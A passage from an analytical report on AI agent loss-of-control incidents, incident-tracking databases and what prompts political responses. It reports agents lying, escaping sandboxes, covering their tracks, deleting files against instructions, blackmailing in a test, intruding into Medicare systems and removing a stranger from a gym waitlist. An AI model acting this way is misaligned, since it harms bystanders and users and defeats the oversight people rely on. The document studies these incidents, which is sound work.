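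The Centre for Long-Term Resilience has since turned the project into a continuing Loss of Control Observatory. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports that the observatory recorded more than 300 incidents in July, nearly twice as many as in June, and more than 1,600 so far in 2026. Most of the reports came from software developers, and most of the incidents did no significant harm. One agent removed a stranger from the waiting list for a popular gym class to give its user the place.

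If the two counts used similar methods, the near doubling from June to July roughly returned the number of incidents to its late-winter level. The original study had counted 319 between February 9 and March 12. The news about Hugging Face also broke in July and may have made people more likely to report what their own agents were doing.

Other databases rely mainly on published reports. The AI Incident Database built its entry on the UK tests from four such reports, including the institute's own. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that it had captured only a small fraction of their incidents, because the news rarely covers an agent that ignores an instruction and deletes some files. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), an entry in the OECD's monitor, logs coverage of the Observatory's July figures as a separate incident, although those figures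 are themselves a count of incidents.

For a May 2026 report that used no news coverage, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their best internal models and to unpublished information. According to The Decoder, the report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including escapes from sandboxes and attempts to cover their tracks. This is stronger evidence than a screenshot and makes it hard to argue that only one company has the problem. Still, METR depended on what the companies were willing to provide.

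Even experts who read the same documents disagree about how serious an incident was. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently rated ten incidents from the AI Incident Database, using the same reports and instructions. Neither had a commercial interest in the ratings. Their agreement on the severity of the harm was only 0.31, which is usually described as "fair" on the scale that Shaffer Shane and his co-authors used. We should not be surprised that people who get their information from headlines, and have very different opinions of AI companies, disagree more.

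### How much seven cases can support

Seven cases can disprove some general claims. The blackmail test shows that legislators will sometimes use elicited evidence, and the Replit deletion shows that spontaneous misbehavior in a real product can pass without a political response. The Medicare intrusion shows that a government may act after an incident that did almost no damage.

The cases in the table cannot establish what produces a response, because there are about as many features as cases and the features overlap. Both cases with clear outside victims date from the summer of 2026, involve OpenAI, and came after years of campaigning and a long run of earlier incidents. We cannot tell whether legislators responded because of the victims or would by then have responded to almost any incident.

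The seven cases are also not independent. The attack on Hugging Face prompted OpenAI to search its records, which is how it found the Medicare intrusion, and Australian ministers already knew about the attack when they heard about the intrusion. All seven cases are included because they became well known, so they are a poor sample for studying why most incidents do not.

A better test would be an intrusion by another company's agents in a country with no AI bill under way. If politicians there reacted as Australia's did, the case that an outside victim matters would be considerably stronger. If they treated it as one more misconfigured test, Australia's response would seem more likely to have resulted from its timing.
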